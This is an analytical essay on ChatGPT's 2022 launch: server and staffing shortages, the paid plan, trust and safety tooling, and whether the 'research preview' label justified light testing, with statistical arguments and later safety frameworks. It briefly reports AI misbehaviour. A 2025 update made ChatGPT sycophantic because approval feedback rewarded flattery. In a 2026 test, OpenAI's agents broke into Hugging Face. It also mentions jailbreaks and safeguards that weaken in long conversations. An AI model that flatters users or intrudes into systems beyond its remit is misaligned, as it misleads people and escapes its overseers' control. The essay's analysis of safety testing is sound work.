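Language models make this kind of shortage worse as more people arrive. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and to choose each one it has to relate every token so far to every other. Morikawa roughly estimates that this takes 10,000 operations for the 100th token in a conversation and a million for the 1,000th. To avoid repeating the work, OpenAI keeps the results for earlier tokens in the GPU's fast memory. But users share that memory, and when it fills up, the system deletes the oldest results. If someone then continues an idle conversation,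 the GPU may have to process all of it again.

Suppose that a conversation is 1,000 tokens long and the next answer takes 200 more. If the earlier results are still in memory, the GPU has to relate each new token to about 1,100 others, so the answer takes about 220,000 operations. If the results have gone, rebuilding them adds about a million. When a share m of answers needs this rebuilding, the average work per answer is:

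220,000 + m × 1,000,000

At 5 per cent, that comes to 270,000 operations, and at 50 per cent, 720,000, nearly three times as much work for the same answer. The two percentages are invented, but a crowded service does delete more conversations, so doubling the number of users can more than double the work.

At first, OpenAI's engineers could not tell how full their servers were. They watched a standard measure of how busy each GPU was, which recorded only whether the chip was calculating. A chip can calculate constantly while it runs short of memory or repeats old work. They later tracked how full the memory was together with how many requests each GPU handled at once, but Morikawa said it took time to work out that this was the right measure. They probably could not have found it much sooner, even with a better forecast, because they needed real traffic to learn from.

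The database connections and the suppliers' limits were more ordinary problems, and the ones a better forecast would most likely have prevented. A database accepts a limited number of connections at a time, but engineers can usually raise the limit or make programs share connections. A supplier will often raise a customer's limit if asked in advance. Two weeks was probably enough time to do both if anyone had expected heavy traffic.

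OpenAI needed more GPUs for ChatGPT, and Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic that it moved computing power from its research teams. The company also looked for spare GPUs wherever Microsoft, its cloud provider, had data centres. Morikawa told Gergely that his small team had to run the service across several regions "from day one". The distance to a GPU mattered little, because the model took so long to write an answer that users would hardly notice the extra delay. Later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took GPUs from some of his own company's teams and gave them to OpenAI, according to Pedro Doria's wiki.

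The trouble continued into 2023. OpenAI's *Outage on multiple models* (2023), a notice on its status page, records a full outage on 23 February that took nearly three hours to resolve. ChatGPT was still running badly when traffic from developers' software had begun returning to normal. The notice gives no cause, so the outage is weak evidence that ChatGPT was still short of capacity. An outage in March involved a different kind of fault. CIO Dive reported that a bug showed some users unfamiliar chat histories and led to nearly four hours of downtime.

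### From an error page to a subscription

OpenAI first responded to the crashes with a friendlier error page. Staff called it the "fail whale", after the nickname for the picture Twitter once showed when it was overloaded. Turley recalled that the page told people ChatGPT was down and showed them a short poem about it, which he thought GPT-3 had written. OpenAI relied on the page through the winter break so that staff could have some sort of holiday. When they came back, he said, they decided that going down all the time was "clearly not viable".

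By his account, the company at first felt it was acceptable for ChatGPT to go down, because it had called the chatbot a research preview and guaranteed nothing. That became uncomfortable once people loved and relied on it.

The paid plan was a response to the same problem. In March 2026 Turley told the BG2 podcast that OpenAI introduced subscriptions "simply because it could shape the demand". He said a product can't go offline every time it is full, and subscriptions were "a way of gracefully turning users away". OpenAI's announcement of the $20 plan on 1 February 2023 supports his account, since the first benefit it listed was access to ChatGPT even at peak times.

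"Simply" is probably too strong. Running the chatbot cost money, and by then it had tens of millions of users who might pay for it. Hao and Warzel reported that some of OpenAI's staff also wanted to sell more products while ChatGPT was popular. But shaping demand explains why OpenAI charged for access at busy times to a service that was otherwise free. It could not quickly get more GPUs, so it had to decide who would use the ones it had, and until February it served whoever got in first.

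Even then, demand exceeded supply. In October 2023 LeadDev quoted Morikawa as saying that ChatGPT would have grown even faster if a shortage of GPUs had not led OpenAI to limit usage. The growth figures therefore partly reflect how many people OpenAI could serve.

### What staff could see of their users

Hao and Warzel reported, without naming their sources, that the tool for monitoring ChatGPT's traffic also failed repeatedly, and that even when it worked, employees struggled to see in detail what users were doing. Turley and Morikawa have described the server crashes on the record, but neither has described this tool.

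However, Turley's account of how OpenAI began tracking usage makes the report easier to believe. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, he said that OpenAI contracted an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was "controversial at the time", because until then OpenAI had cared about whether a demonstration such as DALL·E impressed people. Turley remembered colleagues asking why usage would matter.

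OpenAI had its own dashboard on launch day, the one Turley thought was broken. Counting visits is also different from finding out who is writing scam emails. But if researchers saw little point in counting users, they were unlikely to have built good tools for studying them. That attitude came before the ChatGPT forecast, and it would have left OpenAI badly equipped for a popular product whenever it launched one.

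Sometimes a person noticed what the tools had missed. The Stack reported that soon after the launch, a group worked out how ChatGPT's website communicated with OpenAI's servers and began sending its own requests. An engineer saw that this traffic did not quite match the normal website's. These were the attackers who received cat-themed answers from OpenAI, and staff joined their Discord chat to watch them realise they had been found out.

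The method was clever, but it worked against only one kind of abuse. The engineer recognised the attackers by the form of their requests, so someone using the ordinary website to write malware would have looked like any other user. OpenAI had to examine the content of conversations to catch that person.

The team relied a good deal on people outside OpenAI to find bad answers. Leike told Heaven that some examples had "gone viral on Twitter", while other people "reach out quietly". By March 2023 the examples included songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card details. OpenAI added the jailbreaks it found to the data for training and testing later models. It also had chatbots attack one another and trained ChatGPT to resist the attacks that worked. The company had updated ChatGPT several times by March, but a fault posted in December could easily remain until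 the next update.

Viral posts are a biased sample of what goes wrong, because people share answers that are shocking or funny, and someone who has worked to trick a chatbot wants to show off the result. This may partly explain why Agarwal said that many of the problems the team found were jailbreaks. The launch post had asked particularly for reports of harm in ordinary use. A person who got bad advice about a rash was much less likely to post it on Twitter or send it to a researcher.

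### Why automatic bans were hard

Safety staff also tried to build a feature that would ban repeat abusers automatically, and they struggled with it. Part of the difficulty would have come from the filter's mistakes. Suppose, as before, that the filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and that a harmless user sends ten messages a day for 30 days. That user should expect 0.3 false flags in the month. If the errors fall at random, the chance of getting at least one is:

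1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26 per cent

A rule that bans people after one flag would therefore throw out a quarter of innocent users every month. A rule that bans them after three is much better, because the chance of at least three false flags is:

1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²/2) ≈ 0.36 per cent

With 30,000 users, the second rule would wrongly ban about 108 people a month, and one employee could hear all their appeals. With a million users, it would ban about 3,600. If all 30 million people who had tried ChatGPT by the end of January had used it that much, the rule would have banned about 108,000.

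Real errors would be less evenly spread than this. Because the filter was biased against the word "gay", a gay man writing about his own life might get three flags in an afternoon. A real abuser could try again with another account. Software that handled these cases well would have taken more than two weeks to build, and OpenAI would have needed examples of how people abused ChatGPT, which it could not collect before the launch.

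Until such software existed, people had to do the work. Pedro Doria's wiki describes a trust and safety team without adequate tools to deal with users who got round the rules, abuse of free credits and endless awkward cases. Some staff burned out, some left, and the company reorganised the team. The wiki is an unofficial summary, so its emphasis may differ from Hao's, but its account matches her Atlantic article.

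By then, people at OpenAI were also arguing about what ChatGPT's success meant. Hao told Hendrix that the commercial side saw it as proof of what the technology could earn and wanted to launch more. Others saw a hundred million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that the company should slow down. Neither side was still working from the November forecast. If trust and safety lacked tools in the spring, that was partly because OpenAI had chosen to build other things.

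### How many people to hire

OpenAI had about 300 employees when it launched ChatGPT, and managers were soon asking for more staff because their teams were exhausted. According to Hao's book, Altman wanted to add about 100 people, while other executives wanted 500 or more. They compromised on 250 to 300. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Altman was reluctant because he feared bureaucracy and diluting the company's culture, and OpenAI almost immediately began hiring faster than agreed.

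The published headcounts fit that. OpenAI had roughly 700 employees by October 2023, about 400 more than at launch. That increase is well above the compromise and four times what Altman wanted, though Hao and Morikawa may have counted staff differently.

The dispute is better evidence about what caused the staff shortage than anything said about the launch itself. Everyone involved knew that ChatGPT had an enormous audience, and Altman still wanted the company to grow by only about a third. He objected to large companies, and a more accurate forecast in November would not have removed that objection. The engineers had a similar preference. Morikawa told an audience in October 2023 that they had been trying to stay small "for as long as possible" to keep their scrappy, get-things-done culture, LeadDev reported. He accepted that this left them with a lot of technical debt, or shortcuts in the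 code that would need fixing later.

But the hiring figures cover the whole company. Altman could have kept OpenAI small and still put 20 of his 100 new hires in trust and safety. His preference for a small company explains why OpenAI was short of staff, but not how it divided them among teams.

### What a forecast of a million would have changed

If OpenAI had correctly forecast demand when it decided to launch in mid-November, its staff would have had a head start of less than three weeks. They learned on about 5 December that a million people had signed up in five days.

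The low forecast did harm for longer than that, because staff replaced it with another low forecast. They accepted that ChatGPT was popular but expected interest to fade. According to Mayne, Altman told the Christmas party that it would. Turley said the decision to stop putting up with outages came after the holiday. That makes the delay about seven weeks, from mid-November to early January. If it takes three months to hire and train an abuse reviewer, OpenAI could have had new reviewers in mid-February but would instead have had them in early April. That is a serious delay, but it does not explain why trust and safety was still short of tools and people later in the spring.

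The table compares what OpenAI could and could not have done in two weeks. Staff have described the crashes, but the rest of the table is inference.

| Problem | Possible in two weeks, with a forecast of a million | Not possible in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Too few GPUs | Invite people in steps, limit free messages, or ask for research GPUs early | Buy or rent enough new GPUs |
| Database connections and suppliers' limits | Raise most of them | Probably nothing important |
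| Monitoring tool | Test it under heavy traffic; assign people to read samples of conversations | Build good tools for studying users |
| Automatic bans | Write crude rules and let staff decide doubtful cases | Test a reliable system on real ChatGPT abuse |
| Too few reviewers | Borrow staff from other teams or hire a contractor | Recruit and train a permanent team |

Letting people in gradually would have helped with every problem in the table. OpenAI had done this with DALL·E 2 only months earlier, and doing it again could have kept ChatGPT small enough for the company's existing staff and servers. But OpenAI would have lost the quick burst of feedback it wanted, and probably much of the publicity.

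Preparing for a million users would have helped for only a few days. By the end of January about 30 million people had tried ChatGPT, an average of nearly half a million new users a day since the launch. At that rate, servers and staff for a million would have been too few before Christmas. Even with an accurate forecast of the first week, OpenAI would still have needed to limit how many people could get in.

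A higher forecast might not have made OpenAI more careful. Turley thought it would have changed the launch date, saying he would not have shipped a big product just before a holiday week. But if OpenAI was rushing to get ahead of a rival, as the New York Times and Hao reported, the prospect of a million users would have given Altman more reason to hurry. Altman ran the company, so his view would probably have counted for more than that of Turley, who ran the product.

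The two-week timetable caused trouble regardless of the forecast. For example, ChatGPT launched without a history of past conversations. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that the team had thought it would probably want this feature, and that it was the first thing users asked for. The team left it out because it was "adamant" about getting feedback and data as quickly as possible. Since correctly predicting the need for a feature every user would see did not change the plan, correctly predicting the size of the audience might not have led the team to build better tools for banning people, which hardly any user would see.

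Work on GPT-4 also took people and GPUs that ChatGPT could have used, but this is hard to separate from the low forecast. OpenAI's leaders put GPT-4 first partly because they expected little of a chatbot built on the older model, and the bets in the office pool reflected the same opinion. Even if they had forecast a million users, they would probably have kept most people on GPT-4, which they thought mattered more, but they might have spared a few for ChatGPT.

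The evidence linking the server problems to the forecast is Hao's report that OpenAI provided capacity for 100,000 users. Nobody has said that OpenAI based the size of its trust and safety team on the forecast, or that it considered the team's size at all when planning the launch. It most likely launched with the team it already had. That would have seemed reasonable for the small audience it expected, and the two-week deadline left little time to do anything else.

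Safety staff missed the launch, according to the passage that Willison excerpted, and the forecast had almost nothing to do with it. They may have had an innocent reason, since the launch coincided with NeurIPS, a large AI research conference where many of OpenAI's staff were busy recruiting. A higher forecast would probably have made the launch harder to miss. But even if it expected only 10,000 users, OpenAI could have sent a single message to the people who would have to deal with the abuse, giving them up to two weeks to get ready.

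## Was "research preview" a sound basis for deciding how much testing was enough?

A company can have good reasons for a release even if its forecast turns out to be wrong. The ChatGPT team's reasons depended partly on its belief that it was releasing a research preview. When Agarwal called the risk fine for a research preview, she was assuming that a preview needs less testing than a finished product.

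### Why a preview might need less testing

That assumption is reasonable as long as the preview stays small. A test costs about the same however many people use the product, but the harm it prevents grows with the number of users. Suppose another round of tests would cost $100,000 and remove a fault that does $1,000 of damage in one out of every 100,000 conversations, perhaps by getting a tax rule wrong. If 50,000 people hold ten conversations each, the fault will occur about five times and do $5,000 of damage, so the tests wouldn't be worth the money.

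OpenAI's staff had other arguments, which are stronger together than separately. ChatGPT used much the same model that developers already had, so it added little risk. The company had told the public which faults it knew about. Real users would find faults that no tester had thought of, and it was better to learn about those from GPT-3.5 than from the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. If something went badly wrong, OpenAI could switch off a free demo that it had promised to nobody. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI wanted to release and test every better model it had, by which he meant testing on the public. On this view, two more months in the laboratory would have delayed the lessons to protect a few tens of thousands of people from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong.

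### Was the added risk small?

ChatGPT's makers were right that the model itself was no great advance, so it was fair to expect few new kinds of fault. But Schulman also told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that people could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. That helps everyone, including people who want something harmful and never learned to write a good prompt for GPT-3.5. Marginal risk depends on what people can do after a release that they could not easily do before. Ease of use is a large part of that, and putting the same questions to both models does not measure ease of use.

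Schulman's test was that ChatGPT should be better than earlier models, which doesn't account for how many people would use it. Suppose GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer in ten of every 100,000 conversations and ChatGPT in only eight. ChatGPT would pass the test, but if ten times as many people used it, they would receive eight times as many harmful answers in total. The total would fall only if the number of users grew by less than a quarter.

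Some of those people would have found bad advice anyway, on a website or from a confident relative, and a strict count of marginal risk should subtract those cases. That might remove many of the ordinary factual mistakes. It would probably remove less of the risk from long, sympathetic conversations with people in despair, because few websites offer them. Nobody at OpenAI has described comparing ChatGPT with what people would otherwise have used. OpenAI did compare it with GPT-3.5, but that comparison is little help here because most of ChatGPT's users had never used GPT-3.5.

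### Were the warnings enough?

OpenAI's launch post was candid about the chatbot's faults, and Leike still thought in March 2023 that the company had to "manage expectations, and make it clear this is not a finished product". Such warnings work best for faults that users can check. A programmer can run faulty code and see it fail, but someone asking about a medicine's dose can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one without looking it up, which leaves little reason to ask the chatbot.

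People also stop heeding a general warning once the product has been right a few times. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, calls this overreliance, meaning that users trust a model too much and miss its mistakes. OpenAI thought the risk was greater with GPT-4 than with earlier models because GPT-4's errors were more convincing. Improving a model can therefore make a warning less effective. Warnings to users also can't protect people who never used ChatGPT, such as someone who receives a scam email it helped write.

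The warnings were still worth giving. They are a decent reason to tolerate more errors in a history essay, but they hardly justify testing less for dangerous advice.

### The same fault in front of more people

Even if the risk to each user was small, the number of users soon became much larger than the team had in mind. The expected number of harmful events is:

harmful events = users × conversations per user × failure rate

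Testing measures the failure rate and helps to lower it, but the number of harmful conversations also depends on the number of users. Calling ChatGPT a "preview" was in effect a guess about that number. If one in 100,000 conversations were harmful and each user had ten conversations, 50,000 users would have five harmful conversations in total. Fifty million users, which is between the two published estimates of ChatGPT's audience by the end of January, would have 5,000.

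The benefits of ChatGPT could grow as fast as the harms. If the average conversation does more good than harm, 50 million people gain far more from it than 50,000 do. That is a good argument for releasing it, but it doesn't settle how much to test first. The extra round of tests costs $100,000 whatever the number of users, and it prevents $5,000 of damage with 50,000 users, $100,000 with a million, and $5 million with 50 million. On these invented amounts, the tests that weren't worth doing before the launch had become worth doing by the fifth day.

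A bigger audience can raise the failure rate as well as the number of conversations, because when one user finds a jailbreak and posts it, thousands can copy it. OpenAI can also fix a fault for everyone at once, but only after somebody has noticed it.

### What a clean test can prove

ChatGPT's testers found unwanted answers. Even if OpenAI had tested it in 10,000 conversations and found no serious failure, that would not have shown that the failure rate was zero.

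If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean result very unlikely, and statisticians by convention rule out any value that gives it less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The table applies that rate to three audiences, again assuming ten conversations per user.

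| Users | Conversations | Failures that 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 150 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 3,000 |
| 50 million | 500 million | 150,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be much lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a common middle estimate, gives a failure rate of one in n + 2 after n tests with no failures. At that rate, there would be about 50 failures with the smallest audience and 50,000 with the largest.

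To bring the limit for 50 million users down to 150 failures, the team would have needed ten million clean conversations. At five minutes each, ten people can hold 10,000 test conversations in about two weeks, but ten million would take them 40 years. OpenAI's staff were therefore right that testing by hand could not have shown ChatGPT to be safe for tens of millions of people. For the same reason, testing that was good enough for tens of thousands of users gave them very little evidence about its safety for tens of millions.

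The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of what users will type, which testers' prompts never are. Red-teamers try to break the model, so their prompts are much nastier than the average user's. Ten thousand of their conversations reveal far more about the faults they are looking for than 10,000 ordinary ones would, but almost nothing about other faults. A team that spends two weeks asking about bombs learns little about what the chatbot will tell a lonely person six hours into a conversation, however many clean results it collects.

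### What OpenAI counted in 2025

Almost three years after the launch, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that around 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied those rates to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The table applies them to smaller audiences.

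| People using ChatGPT in a week | Signs of suicidal planning or intent | Signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000, a high guess in the Slack poll | 75 | 35 |
| 100,000, the top bet | 150 | 70 |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 700 |
| 30 million | 45,000 | 21,000 |
| 800 million | 1.2 million | 560,000 |

Only the last row describes a real week. The people who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 may have been less likely to confide in it than the regular users of 2025, and many tried it once and left. Still, the rates show why audience size matters. Two employees could read 150 conversations in a week and ask a psychiatrist about the worst, but nobody could do that with 1.2 million.

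The table counts people in distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. The number of failures also depends on how often it answers such people badly, which OpenAI didn't publish for ordinary traffic. It did publish scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which its new model gave acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time and the previous one 77 per cent. But OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to get wrong and warned that the error rates do not represent average use, so applying the new model's 9 per cent error rate to the 1.2 million would not give a valid estimate of weekly failures.

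The rates are rough. OpenAI said that these conversations are hard to detect and that catching enough of them with its software means accepting some false alarms. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so whether a test finds any bad answers depends partly on who judges them.

Testers should also seek out dangerous subjects, because a random sample may contain too few of them. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking, explicit or implied, in 0.05 per cent of messages, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. If ChatGPT answered all five well, its failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 45 per cent (calculated exactly, because 3/n is too rough for so few tests). If testers instead wrote 300 such messages and every answer was good, that upper limit would drop to 1 per cent.

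OpenAI could have known before launch that it should run a test like that, because Markov and his colleagues had shown in August 2022 how rarely self-harm came up in a random sample of API traffic. The team may have run such a test, but none of the staff who have described the testing mentioned one.

### Did real users find what testers had missed?

Some of the faults that later worried OpenAI most appear only when people use the chatbot in ways that testers don't. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its filter sometimes let harmful text through because it underestimated how serious the text was. A tester who asks one alarming question and notes the reply will not discover that a safeguard weakens after several hours of conversation.

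OpenAI could also measure its fixes on real traffic. In October 2025 it estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers about self-harm and suicide by 65 per cent. It also planned to add emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests it runs on future models before release. This supports Leike's view that developers learn the real problems from use. But these steps came 35 months after the launch, and the estimate implies that the August version had been giving unsatisfactory answers nearly three times as often as the update that replaced it.

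Even before the launch, the two testers' habit of talking to the chatbot all day was a hint about long conversations, but the team took it as a sign that people liked the product.

Turley and Chen defended early release on OpenAI's podcast in 2025. One of them said their philosophy is to "let the models have contact with the world" and reverse whatever doesn't work. OpenAI used to release models the way companies release hardware, rarely and with a need to get each one right. Since ChatGPT, it has worked more like a software company, making frequent updates that it can undo.

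Their example was an update that made ChatGPT flatter people. A small share of heavy users noticed, and OpenAI responded quickly. But user feedback had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, and people sometimes approve of being flattered. One of the guests said that this signal can make a model more sycophantic if it is badly balanced.

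How many users does a company need in order to learn? Take the fault that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000. A private test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it even once, which is the best argument for going public. If one in ten of the people who meet the fault reports it, the chance that OpenAI has received at least one report after N conversations is:

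1 − e^(−N × 0.00001 × 0.1)

| Conversations | Times the fault occurs | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5 | 39 per cent |
| 5 million | 50 | 99 per cent |
| 500 million | 5,000 | Almost 100 per cent |

OpenAI would learn a great deal about this fault by going from half a million conversations to five million, but almost nothing more by going on to 500 million. Unless somebody fixed it, the fault would then occur a hundred times as often as it did at five million. Larger audiences do reveal rarer faults, but OpenAI would have learned most of what it said it wanted to know from the first few hundred thousand users, and only if somebody was reading the reports.

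Leike told Heaven that although problems were hard to foresee, the company should still deal in advance with the ones it did foresee. It had foreseen both jailbreaks and invented facts before the launch.

### Could OpenAI have taken it back?

OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any moment, and Turley says it meant to after about a month. If it had, there would have been far fewer conversations, and the light testing would be easier to defend. But switching it off became harder each week as people came to rely on it. Even an outage felt unacceptable to the staff, and from February some users were paying for the chatbot.

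Undoing an update is much easier than withdrawing a product, because users can go back to the previous version. The first ChatGPT had no previous version. Neither remedy undoes the effects of past conversations, which is a minor problem if an answer was too flattering but a serious one if somebody acted on dangerous advice.

One guest on OpenAI's podcast said that thinking about the worst case is right for bioweapons, but that doing so where the stakes are lower would make the company block many valuable uses. ChatGPT in 2022 was surely too weak to be much help with a bioweapon. Suicide fits neither category well. The stakes look low in a demo because it happens to one person at a time and concerns a tiny share of conversations, but it cannot be undone, and with enough users it happens every week. So whether the stakes are low depends partly on how many people have access.

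### The race, and the case for waiting

Critics of the launch also argued that it made other companies hurry, a harm that does not depend on the number of conversations. In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discuss how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. One way is to send costly signals, statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to keep its word.

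Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought OpenAI had tried to send such a signal by publishing a system card with GPT-4, but that ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed it. Competitors afraid of falling behind had tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google had created a "green lane" for faster approval. The three thought Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur" by holding Claude back until another company had a similar product. They presumed that OpenAI had seen no need for detailed safety testing because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use.

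Toner was not a neutral observer, since she was one of the directors who had learned of the launch from Twitter. According to people familiar with the matter, Altman confronted her about the paper and said she had harmed the company. But OpenAI had already conceded part of the paper's argument. In the GPT-4 system card, it wrote that racing between developers could lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching the model. It also wrote that it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet publicity may do little to prevent a race when a new ability is easy for people to use. The passage does not name those deployments, but no other OpenAI release of the time fits the description nearly as well as ChatGPT.

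While OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back, partly to avoid a race, it set one off by releasing a weaker model after a two-week sprint. The company could fairly answer that Google's managers chose to hurry and that another good chatbot would have alarmed them sooner or later, so the launch probably changed when the race began more than whether it did. Even so, the preview label gave no protection against this risk, because a competitor's engineers could try ChatGPT as easily as anyone else.

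OpenAI's staff have not accepted that they should have waited. The podcast guests recalled arguing over whether two more weeks would produce a better model. One was glad they hadn't waited, because they got so much feedback, and he thought deliberating "in a vacuum" was no substitute for releasing the product. Later events give him some support. OpenAI was still improving its safeguards for long conversations in 2025, so a few more months in the laboratory in 2022 would probably not have exposed the safeguards' weaknesses. But this only justifies releasing ChatGPT to some people, not to everybody at once.

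### What would have limited the audience

The term "research preview" described the release without changing who could use ChatGPT or what OpenAI had to do next. It did not cap sign-ups, set a closing date, specify a level of use at which staff had to stop and reconsider, or require them to test again under any conditions. In December 2022, only a shortage of GPUs limited ChatGPT's use.

By the standard of *Decoding Intentions*, the label was also not a "costly signal", because OpenAI faced no penalty when the experiment stopped being small. A public promise to admit no more than 100,000 people before a review would have been one, since everyone could have seen the company break it. CSET calls this kind of commitment "tying hands".

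Other developers were already limiting access to their chatbots. The Decoder's report on the launch noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had decided not to release a chatbot called Sparrow, also trained with human feedback, because of safety concerns. Google was letting people try another chatbot, LaMDA, in a test environment. OpenAI had used a waitlist for DALL·E 2. The table compares the options OpenAI had for ChatGPT. The effects it lists are inferences from how fast people signed up.

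| Measure | How it works | Likely effect in December 2022 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | Tells people to expect faults | A million sign-ups in five days | Limits nothing |
| Waitlist | Staff choose how many people to admit, and when | Growth no faster than staff could read reports | Slower feedback; the keenest people come first |
| Cap of 100,000 users | Sign-ups stop at a fixed number | Full within a day or two | Somebody still has to decide what happens next |
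| Review at each tenfold rise | Staff test again and check their own numbers at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users | Two reviews in the first five days, a third by about early January | Does little unless sign-ups stop during the review |

Reviewing at each tenfold rise in users makes sense because the number of failures that the old tests cannot rule out has also grown tenfold. But at 200,000 sign-ups a day, another 600,000 people would join during a three-day review, so OpenAI would also have needed to cap sign-ups.

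The review could also have solved the problem with testers' prompts. Once real people were using ChatGPT, staff could have drawn a random sample of 10,000 conversations, masked the personal details as Markov and his colleagues had done with API traffic, and looked for serious failures. At two minutes per conversation, this would have taken four people about two weeks. They would have needed to add conversations that the filter had flagged, because the random sample would have included too few about rare dangers such as suicide. They would also have had to repeat this at each step, since the first 100,000 users would not be typical of the next million.

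Most of OpenAI's case for light testing would hold up if the company had capped the number of users and scheduled a review. The audience would have been as small as the team assumed, real use would have revealed the model's faults, and closing the demo would have disappointed 100,000 people instead of 30 million. Without those limits, the case depended on a forecast of the audience's size that was out of date within a week. The team's claim that the model was no worse than its predecessors still holds, but it covered only the failure rate.

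With a queue, people who would have benefited from ChatGPT would have had to wait, and OpenAI would have lost much of the excitement that made it famous. If Altman was hurrying to beat a rival, he would have disliked losing that excitement most of all. Holding the chatbot back altogether, as critics preferred, would have had greater drawbacks and taught OpenAI less.

Developers have since accepted such drawbacks for their strongest models. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article about companies that restrict access because they fear misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills that the company did not intend to release to the public.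 That model was also called a preview, but only partners chosen by Anthropic could use it.

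## Does calling a release a preview change what must be tested today?

A company that launched a research preview today would still have to test it, at least if the model were among the most powerful. Companies' safety policies and the new laws base their requirements mostly on what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it. The label can still delay publication of the test results, as it did for a Google model in 2025. In California and New York, a developer could try to argue that a preview does not count as a release. The ChatGPT team's case depended on expected usage, which has no formal role in OpenAI's policy or in the laws, although the actual number of users does matter under European law.

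### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself.

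1. OpenAI measures a new frontier model's abilities in each area before releasing it.
2. It compares the results with two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.
3. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. A Critical model needs them during development too.

These steps don't include the expected number of users. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is rated High however many users it has, and calling it a preview doesn't lower the rating.

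Ignoring the audience makes more sense for these dangers than for everyday ones, because a single user could cause a catastrophe. But the audience still matters somewhat. Suppose one user in a million would try to misuse such a model. The chance that N users include at least one such person is about 1 − e^(−N/1,000,000), or 5 per cent for 50,000 users, 63 per cent for a million and almost 100 per cent for 50 million. After the first few million users, a larger audience adds little to that chance, while the total harm from a fault that harms one user at a time keeps growing with the audience.

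The framework mostly leaves out faults of that second kind. According to The Decoder, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be included. A suicide after a bad conversation is irreversible, but it isn't novel, and such deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe only if thousands were counted together. OpenAI tests for such harms separately.

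OpenAI also reviews a model again if the way it offers the model changes so much that the earlier findings no longer apply. The framework's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model and publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not a sudden rise in users. Another clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Schulman reasoned similarly in 2022 when he judged ChatGPT against models already available, although the framework attaches conditions, such as publicly announcing the change.

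In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. By November, the company required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company checks whether its protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". "Access" probably means what the model itself can reach, such as the internet, because most of the post is about that, but it could mean how many people can use the model.

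The new process is still much stricter than anything OpenAI's staff have described for ChatGPT's launch. An internal safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In 2022 the outside directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

### Research previews since ChatGPT

OpenAI has kept using the label, but usually for releases to a limited group. In 2025 it released Operator (an agent that could use a web browser), GPT-4.5 (then its largest model) and Codex (an agent that writes software) as research previews, and it published a safety document with each.

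| Release | Label | First users | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Research preview | Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan in the United States | System card, same day |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Research preview | Subscribers to the same plan, and paying developers | System card, same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Experimental | Paying subscribers and developers, then everyone within days | Model card, about three weeks later |
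| Codex, May 2025 | Research preview | Subscribers to the $200 plan and business customers | Addendum to an existing system card, same day |
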